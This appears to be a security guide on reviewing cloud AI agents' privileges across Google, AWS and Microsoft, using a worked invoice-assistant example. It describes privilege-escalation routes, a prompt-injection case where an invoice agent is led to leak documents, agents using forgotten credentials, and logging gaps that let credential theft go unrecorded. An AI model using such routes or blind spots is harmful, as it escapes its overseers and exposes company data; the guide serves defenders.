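Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, calls this the "blueprint blast radius" in the first part of its series *Entra Agent ID* (2026). It puts the maximum at 250 agent identities for each blueprint in each tenant, which is a company's own Entra directory. The true number can be higher because, according to Microsoft, the limit applies to outside platforms that create agents under their own permissions, but not to Microsoft's agent products, Foundry and Copilot Studio.

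A vendor can also publish a blueprint for other companies to use. The agent identities then belong to each customer's tenant, but the vendor keeps the credentials, so an intruder at the vendor could act as its agents at every customer. The Drift theft similarly exposed hundreds of companies through one intrusion. In the last part of its series, Datadog advises customers to create their own version of the blueprint if they can, and to use certificates or federated credentials instead of client secrets, which resemble passwords and easily end up in code.

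#### Dangerous permissions that Microsoft allows

Microsoft stops administrators from giving agents some of the most powerful permissions. Compass Security (2026) tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, and Microsoft blocked only 97. The other 944 included six that the company considers dangerous. For example, Microsoft blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets its holder add credentials to applications.

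In a demonstration, a Compass Security researcher used the account of a blueprint's owner to add a credential to the blueprint. The researcher then logged in as one of its agents and used one of the six permissions to make the owner a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra. This works only if the agent already has such a permission, but companies should still treat a blueprint's owners as having all the permissions of its agents. A blueprint's sponsor, the person accountable for an agent, has no such control.

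An administrator can also overlook permissions that agents inherit from their blueprint, because these don't appear when the administrator looks up the agent identity. To find them, the administrator has to check which permissions the blueprint passes on and which ones the company has approved for the blueprint.

Microsoft has fixed a separate flaw in the Agent ID Administrator role, which it intended for managing agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the identity security company Silverfort, reports that holders of the role could also make themselves owners of ordinary applications' accounts in the tenant, then add credentials and log in as those applications. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out the fix on 9 April. Silverfort suspects that the permission check failed because Microsoft built agent identities on the same type of account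 that applications use.

### How the three designs compare

| | Google Agent Identity | AWS AgentCore | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents share | No identity by default | Possibly an execution role; each has its own workload identity | The blueprint's credentials and any inherited permissions |
| Does a copied token for the provider's own services work elsewhere? | No, by default | Yes, for the execution role's credentials | Probably; Compass Security received an ordinary bearer token |
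| How an agent acts for a user | With the user's token, from the vault | With the user's token, stored for that agent and user | With a token that names both the user and the agent |
| How agents appear in logs | Under their own identity, with the user's if acting for one | Under the execution role for AWS resources | As ordinary applications or users in the audit log |

Google's design gives the best protection against copied tokens. The agent token in Compass Security's test lasted about ten minutes, which limits how long a thief can use a copy. But someone who has stolen the blueprint's credential can keep requesting new tokens.

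Microsoft's tokens for delegated access name both the user and the agent, so the service that receives one can see that the agent is acting for the user. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains that users must consent and that a blueprint can't open a login page itself, so another application has to log the user in and pass on the token. Microsoft also says that blueprints can use refresh tokens to keep working for a user in the background. A blueprint's credentials may therefore be valuable even when its agents have few permissions of their own.

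Google's logs record both the agent and the user when the agent acts on the user's behalf. If the invoice assistant uses its own authority to answer an intern, the logs record only the assistant. The company would need the application's records to find out who asked.

Microsoft's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other accounts by default. An agent identity appears as a service principal, the type of account that applications use, and an agent with an optional user account appears as a user. An investigator has to look up each account's ID to find out whether it belongs to an agent. Datadog shows that Entra's sign-in logs, by contrast, include a field for the type of agent.

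According to AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity*, AWS logs all AgentCore Identity operations. An investigator should therefore be able to see when an agent retrieved a user's Google token, but will need Google's logs to see which emails or files the agent then opened.

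## How to review an agent deployment's privileges

A review compares what an agent can access with what its task requires, so that the company can remove unneeded privileges. The order of the steps matters because the reviewer needs to know which identity the agent runs as before working out what it can access.

| Step | Question | Evidence to collect | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Which agents, interpreters and connectors exist, and which identity does each one use? | The platforms' own lists and the company's register | The lists match, and every entry has an owner |
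| 2. Effective access | What can each identity do? | Roles, scopes, boundaries and denials at every level | The agent's task explains every permission |
| 3. Control | Who can change the agent, run code in it or choose its role? | Holders of the relevant permissions, and people who can change the source code | The company would trust each of them with everything the agent can reach |
| 4. Other projects | Where else does the identity have access? | Policies on other projects, folders and the organisation; sharing settings | Each grant covers the smallest resource that works |
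| 5. Delegated tokens | Whose accounts can the agent use? | User consents, delegation settings, vaults and stored keys | Each token covers only the accounts and data the task needs |
| 6. Defaults | Does anything still use a provider's default identity or generated role? | A second inventory, after the changes | Nothing in production does |
| 7. Denied actions | Do the limits work? | Results from an isolated test project | The services refuse every forbidden request and allow every necessary one |
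| 8. Revocation | How quickly can the company cut the agent off? | A timed rehearsal | Someone other than the developer can do it within the time the company has set |

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant has 40 storage buckets, 28 in the project finance-agents and 12 in finance-archive. The assistant is one of six agents on Agent Engine in finance-agents. It needs to read one bucket there, which holds the invoices, and one shared mailbox, where suppliers send questions. The mailbox is one of the company's 600 ordinary Google Workspace accounts, and several people in finance can open it.

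The developers were in a hurry and kept the default service agent. They used a service account with domain-wide delegation and a Gmail scope to access the mailbox. They downloaded that account's key and packaged it with the agent's code.

### Listing agents and their identities

On Agent Engine, the console's Deployments page shows the identity of each agent in the selected project. The API returns it in the effectiveIdentity field. According to Google Cloud, this field contains the name of the service agent or service account if the agent has no identity of its own. The field is better evidence than a design document, which may describe an identity that nobody set up. The reviewer has to repeat the check in every project and list Ray clusters, Dialogflow agents and vendors' connectors separately.

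On AWS, the reviewer lists runtimes, harnesses, code interpreters and custom browsers in every region, with the execution role of each. CloudTrail records of creation calls can reveal resources missing from the company's register.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most specific official advice on this step. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance tells organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. The comparison can reveal unregistered agents, which have no known owner, and registered agents that are no longer running, which may have left grants and tokens behind.

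At the example company, the register lists five agents and the console shows six. The extra one is a prototype whose developer has left. All six run as the default service agent.

### Working out what the assistant can reach

The reviewer now uses the formula to work out that service agent's effective access. Its role on finance-agents still includes the four storage permissions that Unit 42 found, the token's scopes cover storage, and the company has set no boundary or deny policy. The assistant can therefore read all 28 buckets in the project, 27 more than it needs.

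For an AWS agent, the total should also include any access that the buckets' own policies grant, and the permissions of every interpreter the agent may call.

The reviewer next lists everyone who controls the agent. On Agent Engine, this includes everyone with the aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update permission and everyone who can get a change into the source code that an automated system deploys. On AWS, it includes people with the InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand permission, people who can submit code to an interpreter that has a role, and people with iam:PassRole for any role that AgentCore can assume.

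The invoice assistant's list has four developers and a contractor. The contractor has no storage role, but can update the assistant and so can read the payroll bucket through it. The company can pass this step by trusting the contractor with payroll data, removing the contractor's permission to update the assistant, or removing the assistant's access to the bucket. It plans to remove the assistant's access and, until then, has a second person approve the contractor's changes.

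### Grants elsewhere and keys in storage

A search for the service agent's address in other projects shows that it has the Storage Object Viewer role on the whole finance-archive project. That adds the remaining 12 buckets, for a total of 40. A reviewer who had looked only at the agent's own project would have reported 28.

If the company uses Google's per-agent identities, searching for one agent's identifier isn't enough. The reviewer should also look for grants to all agents in a project or organisation, at every level from the bucket up.

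Mailbox access is the bigger problem. The Workspace Admin console lists the delegated service account with its Gmail scope, which lets anyone who holds the account's key open any of the 600 mailboxes. The key is inside the assistant's package in the staging bucket, one of the 28 buckets that every agent in the project can read. All six agents can therefore open all 600 mailboxes, although only one agent works with email.

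NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, ordinary text files and logs, and that an agent pursuing a goal may find and use forgotten credentials even without an attacker. The reviewer should therefore search storage, code and logs for keys, and also read the list of approved connections.

### Replacing the defaults

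The company deploys a replacement assistant with its own Agent Identity and grants it the Storage Object Viewer role on only the invoice bucket. Google doesn't let agent identities hold the older "legacy bucket" roles, so a team that used one has to choose a different role.

For email, a member of the finance team logs in as the shared account and approves read-only access for the assistant. The resulting token gives access only to that mailbox. The company keeps it in a token vault, deletes the downloaded key and removes the delegation.

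The table shows the effect if the other five agents need access to eight buckets between them, no two need the same bucket, and none needs payroll.

| | Before the review | After the invoice assistant moves | After all six agents move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets the invoice assistant can read | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Mailboxes the invoice assistant can read | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Mailboxes each other agent can read | 600 | 0 | 0 |
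| Agents that can read the payroll bucket | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Pairs of an agent and a bucket it can read | 240 | 201 | 9 |

The middle column shows why fixing one agent isn't enough. The assistant can no longer read 39 of the buckets, but the other five agents can still read all 40, so 5 × 40 + 1 = 201 agent-bucket pairs remain. Deleting the key has a much larger effect because it cuts off every agent's access to the mailboxes.

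Once the owner has deleted any of the six that nobody uses and the rest have moved, an administrator should remove the default service agent's roles from both projects. Otherwise, the next developer who accepts the default will get an agent that can read all 40 buckets.

### What breaks when the company cuts rights

The replacement assistant fails as soon as it starts because its code lists the project's buckets to find the one with the invoices, and a role on one bucket doesn't allow that. The developers should put the bucket's name in the configuration. Granting permission to list buckets would also work, but it would let an intruder see which other buckets the project contains.

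Other failures appear later:

- Another agent compiles a quarterly report from finance-archive. If an administrator removes the old grant in January, nobody may notice until the end of March.
- Some suppliers send invoices to individual employees. The assistant used to find these by searching everyone's email, and employees now have to forward them to the shared mailbox.
- When somebody in finance leaves, the team changes the shared mailbox's password. Google then revokes tokens with mail scopes, so somebody has to approve the assistant again.

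The company could have found the quarterly report by logging file reads for a full quarter before removing the grant. But those logs would have recorded only the service agent that all six agents shared, not which of the six read each file. It is therefore better to give each agent its own identity first, copy over the access it seems to need, and then remove what the logs show it doesn't use. This leaves some excess access in place for a few months, so for payroll data the company may prefer to remove the access at once and fix whatever fails.

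### Testing that the services refuse

A policy that looks right can still contain a mistake, so the reviewer should attempt the forbidden actions. ASD's ACSC recommends testing agents in a sandbox before production. A separate project with invented invoices and two test mailboxes is a safe place to do this, because a forbidden request that succeeds there exposes no real data. The project should be in the same folder as finance-agents so that it inherits the same policies.

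| Request from the test agent | Expected result | Check that the test is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the invoice bucket | Allowed | The file's contents are correct |
| Read a file in the bucket next to it | Refused | An administrator can read the same file |
| Change a file in the invoice bucket | Refused | An administrator can change it |
| Read the second test mailbox | Refused | Its owner can open it |
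| Send an email from the first mailbox | Refused | Its owner can send one |
| Grant itself another role | Refused | An administrator can make the same grant |
| Use the agent's token on another computer | Refused | The same token works inside the runtime |

The checks in the last column matter because a request can fail for reasons unrelated to privileges. For example, a misspelled bucket name also produces an error, which a tester might mistake for a denial.

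The tester should send these requests with ordinary code in the runtime rather than ask the model to send them. A model may decline to open a payroll file because the request looks suspicious, but open it when someone rewords the request. Only a refusal by the storage or mail service shows that the permission is missing. IAM changes take time to apply, so the tester should repeat any surprising result later.

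A test copy of the agent has its own identity, so testing it can't reveal a forgotten grant to the production agent. To check for one, the reviewer can put an empty bucket in each real project and confirm that the production agent can't open either bucket.

### What an attacker could still do

After the review, someone who takes over the assistant can still read every invoice and every message in the shared mailbox, including suppliers' bank details and prices. The mailbox may also receive login links or password resets for suppliers' websites. The Composio attacker intercepted such links, so the company should register its accounts on those websites under an address that no agent can read.

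Suppliers can still include instructions to the model in the invoices and emails that the assistant has to read. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates one of the risks listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit, with an invoice-processing agent tricked into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The read-only scope prevents the assistant from sending emails from the shared mailbox, but not from sending data out through another tool, such as the function that downloads suppliers' logos from the web. The company could limit that function to an approved list of addresses, or remove it.

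The assistant may also repeat a false claim to an employee, for example that a supplier has a new bank account. Permissions don't prevent this, because the assistant is allowed to answer the employee's question. The finance team should confirm such changes by calling a number it already has.

### Planning revocation

For each credential, the plan should name who can revoke it, where they do it, and what else will stop working when they do. Before the review, cutting off the assistant's storage access meant removing a role that six agents used. Now an administrator can remove a single bucket grant, and the mailbox's owner can withdraw the assistant's access to email. Neither action affects any other agent.

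ASD's ACSC tells organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A rehearsal should measure the time from the decision to cut off the agent's access to the first refused request. It should also include a day when the developer is away, because an attack can happen then too.

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, from the security company Elastic, recommends suspending the suspect's iam:PassRole permission, deleting the new AgentCore resource to stop its sessions, and rotating the role's credentials if somebody has misused them. A role has no permanent key to replace, so an administrator can instead attach a policy that denies requests from any session that began before a certain time. Without such a policy, copied credentials keep working until they expire, even after the resource is deleted.

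### What CloudTrail records

AWS divides the events in CloudTrail into management events, such as creating an agent, and data events, such as running a command in one. By default, CloudTrail records only management events. The calls that an attacker would use to take a role's credentials are all data events, as BeyondTrust found:

| Resource | CloudTrail's default record | What data events add | Where the content appears |
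|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | Creation | Each command's caller, time, source address and target | A log group that AWS creates automatically |
| Code Interpreter | Creation | Each session and each submission of code | Application logs, if the customer sets up their delivery |
| Custom Browser | Creation | Each session and each connection to control the browser | Nowhere; the usage logs cover only the session as a whole |

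Reading a file in S3 is also a data event. With CloudTrail's default settings, an intruder could take an agent's credentials and use them to copy a bucket's contents without either action being logged.

Customers have to switch on CloudTrail data events for each type of resource and pay extra for them. AWS's *Logging data events* lists the built-in code interpreter and customers' own interpreters as separate types, so a company that selects only one may miss the other. It also lists the token vault and workload identities, which a company should select if it wants to know when an agent fetched a user's token. The company should then run a test to confirm that the event arrives. Data events don't appear in CloudTrail's Event history, even when they are switched on.

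CloudTrail data events don't contain the commands or code. For Gateway, the AgentCore service that connects agents to tools, AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* says AWS also removes request and response contents. Investigators therefore need both CloudTrail, to identify the caller, and the separate logs that contain the commands.

BeyondTrust suggests an alert for any logged command that mentions the metadata service. This would catch a careless insider, but not a malicious tool or dependency, which can fetch the credentials from inside the agent without anyone submitting a command. It would also miss some disguised commands. The absence of alerts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has taken the credentials.

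The logs can expose credentials. In BeyondTrust's test, the interpreter's application log contained both the submitted code and its output, which included the role's credentials. Anyone who could read the log could have used them until they expired. Companies should turn this logging on but let only a few people read the logs.

For custom browsers, logging can't fill the gap, which is another reason to run them without an execution role.

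Elastic offers a detection rule that searches CloudTrail's default records every five minutes for new AgentCore resources with a role attached. An analyst then checks whether the creator normally deploys agents and whether the role is broader than the work requires. To reduce false alarms, the rule ignores resources that CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, creates on someone's behalf, so a company should review its CloudFormation changes separately. The rule also can't detect misuse of an existing agent.

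### What Google's audit logs record

Google always keeps Admin Activity logs, which record configuration changes. Data Access logs, which record reading and most handling of users' data, are off by default except for BigQuery. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists which actions each type of log records, and its *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes both types for Cloud Storage.

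| Action | Log | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Create, change or delete an agent's memory | Admin Activity | Yes |
| Retrieve memories | Data Access | No |
| Read a conversation | Data Access | No |
| Add to or change a conversation | Data Access | No |
| Run code in an agent's sandbox | Data Access | No |
| Read a file in a bucket | Data Access | No |

With these defaults, the company could discover that somebody had planted a false memory, but not that somebody had read every conversation and copied the payroll bucket. It can't recover the missing records later, so if it hadn't switched on Data Access logs before the review, it can't find out whether anyone used the assistant's access to the other 39 buckets.

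Google Cloud's list of audited operations doesn't include the calls that create or update an agent on Agent Engine, though these calls may still be logged. Changing an agent's code is one of the main ways to take over its identity, so the reviewer should make a harmless update in the test project and check that it appears in the audit log.

Three details can make an investigator think that nothing happened:

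- Google stores entries in the project that owns the resource. When the assistant reads a file in finance-archive, the entry appears there and not in finance-agents. A company can collect logs from all its projects in one place.
- The Logs Viewer role doesn't show Data Access logs in their default location. The investigator needs the Private Logs Viewer role.
- Google's command-line tool shows only the last day's entries unless the user asks for older ones.

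#### Which identity appears

The log entry for a file read depends on how the assistant was acting:

| How the assistant acts | Identity in Google's log |
|---|---|
| As the default service agent | The service agent, which is the same for all six agents |
| As itself, with its own agent identity | The invoice assistant |
| For a user, with delegated authority | The invoice assistant and the user |

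Moving to an agent identity therefore improves investigations as well as permissions. When the assistant uses its own authority, the company's application still has to record who made each request, with a time or request number that an investigator can match to Google's log entry.

An investigator should also search more than one field. Google Cloud puts the caller's email address in one field and a more general identifier in another, and it sometimes removes the email address for privacy. An agent identity isn't an email address, so a search by email address that worked for service accounts may not find it.

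The shared mailbox creates a similar problem because the assistant's token represents the mailbox's account, which several people also use. If a message disappears, the account name alone won't show who deleted it, although the token's read-only scope rules out the assistant.

### Changes after deployment

An agent's access can grow without anyone editing its policy. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose owners checked its permissions only when they deployed it. An attacker later takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

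Providers can change the roles they manage. When AWS adds an action to a ready-made policy, everyone with that policy receives it. AgentCore's release notes record a change to such policies involving GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId, which AWS says accepts a user ID without proof of login. During the review, a company can save each managed role's list of permissions and have a script report any later differences. It could also write its own role, which changes only when the company edits it, but the agent may then fail if the service starts to require a new permission.

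A new tool can be harder to notice than a policy change. Letting the assistant send email requires a wider Gmail scope, which somebody has to approve, but adding a tool that opens web pages may require no new permission and still give the assistant a way to send invoices to a stranger. A review triggered only by policy changes would miss this, so changes to the agent's tools should trigger one too. ASD's ACSC recommends an approved list of tools and versions, which makes such changes easy to detect.

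The data covered by an existing grant can also change. If someone saves a salary spreadsheet in the invoice bucket, the assistant can read it. The bucket's owner therefore needs to know that an agent reads everything there.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A provider changes a managed role | Effective access, and who can run code in the agent |
| Developers add or update a tool | What the tool can contact, and whether it can run code |
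| An administrator grants a role on a folder or project | Grants into other projects |
| Someone joins a group that can edit the agent | The list of people who control the agent |
| A user connects another account | Delegated tokens and the revocation plan |

Companies should still repeat the whole review from time to time, because some changes won't trigger one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that quarterly access reviews can't keep up when the number of agents grows daily. But comparing the register with the running agents every quarter would have found the example company's abandoned prototype.

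### Removing an agent

Deleting an agent from the console doesn't remove everything that gave it access. Google Cloud leaves behind inactive grants for a deleted agent identity. These are fairly harmless because no replacement agent can use them, but they make the policies harder to read, and a later reviewer may waste time looking for an agent that no longer exists.

A leftover service account is more dangerous because anyone who can attach it to a new agent, obtain its tokens or find an old key can still use its roles. An old AWS execution role carries the same risk as long as AgentCore can assume it and someone has permission to pass it.

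The company can retire its abandoned prototype in this order:

1. Copy any logs that it has to keep.
2. Revoke users' tokens and API keys at the services that issued them. Deleting the agent doesn't do this.
3. Stop the agent and delete it.
4. Remove its grants from every project, folder and bucket, including files and calendars that employees shared with it.
5. Delete its service account or execution role, after checking that nothing else uses it.
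6. Delete its memories, code packages and container images if nobody needs them.
7. Mark it as removed in the register, with the date.

At the example company, the prototype runs as the shared service agent, so nobody can delete that identity or remove its roles until the other agents have moved off it. Separate identities also avoid this problem.

To confirm the removal, the reviewer can search all policies for the old identifier and try one of the old API keys. The search should find nothing, and the key should fail.

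### Where official guidance gives a test

A reviewer can directly check a few of the requirements in the joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Others depend on decisions that the guidance leaves to the company.

| Recommendation from ASD's ACSC | How the invoice review can test it |
|---|---|
| Compare the registry with running agents | Count the differences, which should be zero |
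| Deny access to agents that aren't registered | Deploy an unregistered test agent and check that it can't reach company data |
| Keep agents from changing their own privileges | Have the test agent try to grant itself a role |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Check that the agent can't change or delete audit logs |
| Use just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | First decide which actions are high-impact |
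| Limit privileges to the minimum the task requires | First write down what the task requires |

The advice about logs is hard to follow literally because an agent normally has to log its own work, and Google's suggested roles for agents include one for this. A sensible reading is that an agent may add entries to its own application log but must not be able to alter or delete the audit logs that Google or AWS writes. Keeping copies of the audit logs in a separate project makes this easier to enforce.

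The guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It gives no threshold, so companies could reasonably disagree about whether reading supplier invoices qualifies. A company that applies the guidance more strictly would keep bank details out of the assistant's storage bucket.

The recommendation to require human approval also needs judgement. ASD's ACSC says that a person should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. The invoice assistant only reads files, so asking for approval each time it opens one would mostly teach employees to click "allow". If the company later lets it change suppliers' bank details, approval for that action would be worth the interruption.

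NIST's own work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper that asked organisations how they identify, authorise and audit agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has released a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write in place of "AI".

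Requirements that are easier to test may come from a separate NIST project, which adapts its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects. However, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last in the release order and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series.

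OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agentic applications includes identity and privilege abuse. The list helps reviewers check whether they have overlooked any types of attack, but it doesn't specify how much access is too much. For the invoice assistant, the company has to set that limit itself by writing down that the task needs one bucket and one mailbox.
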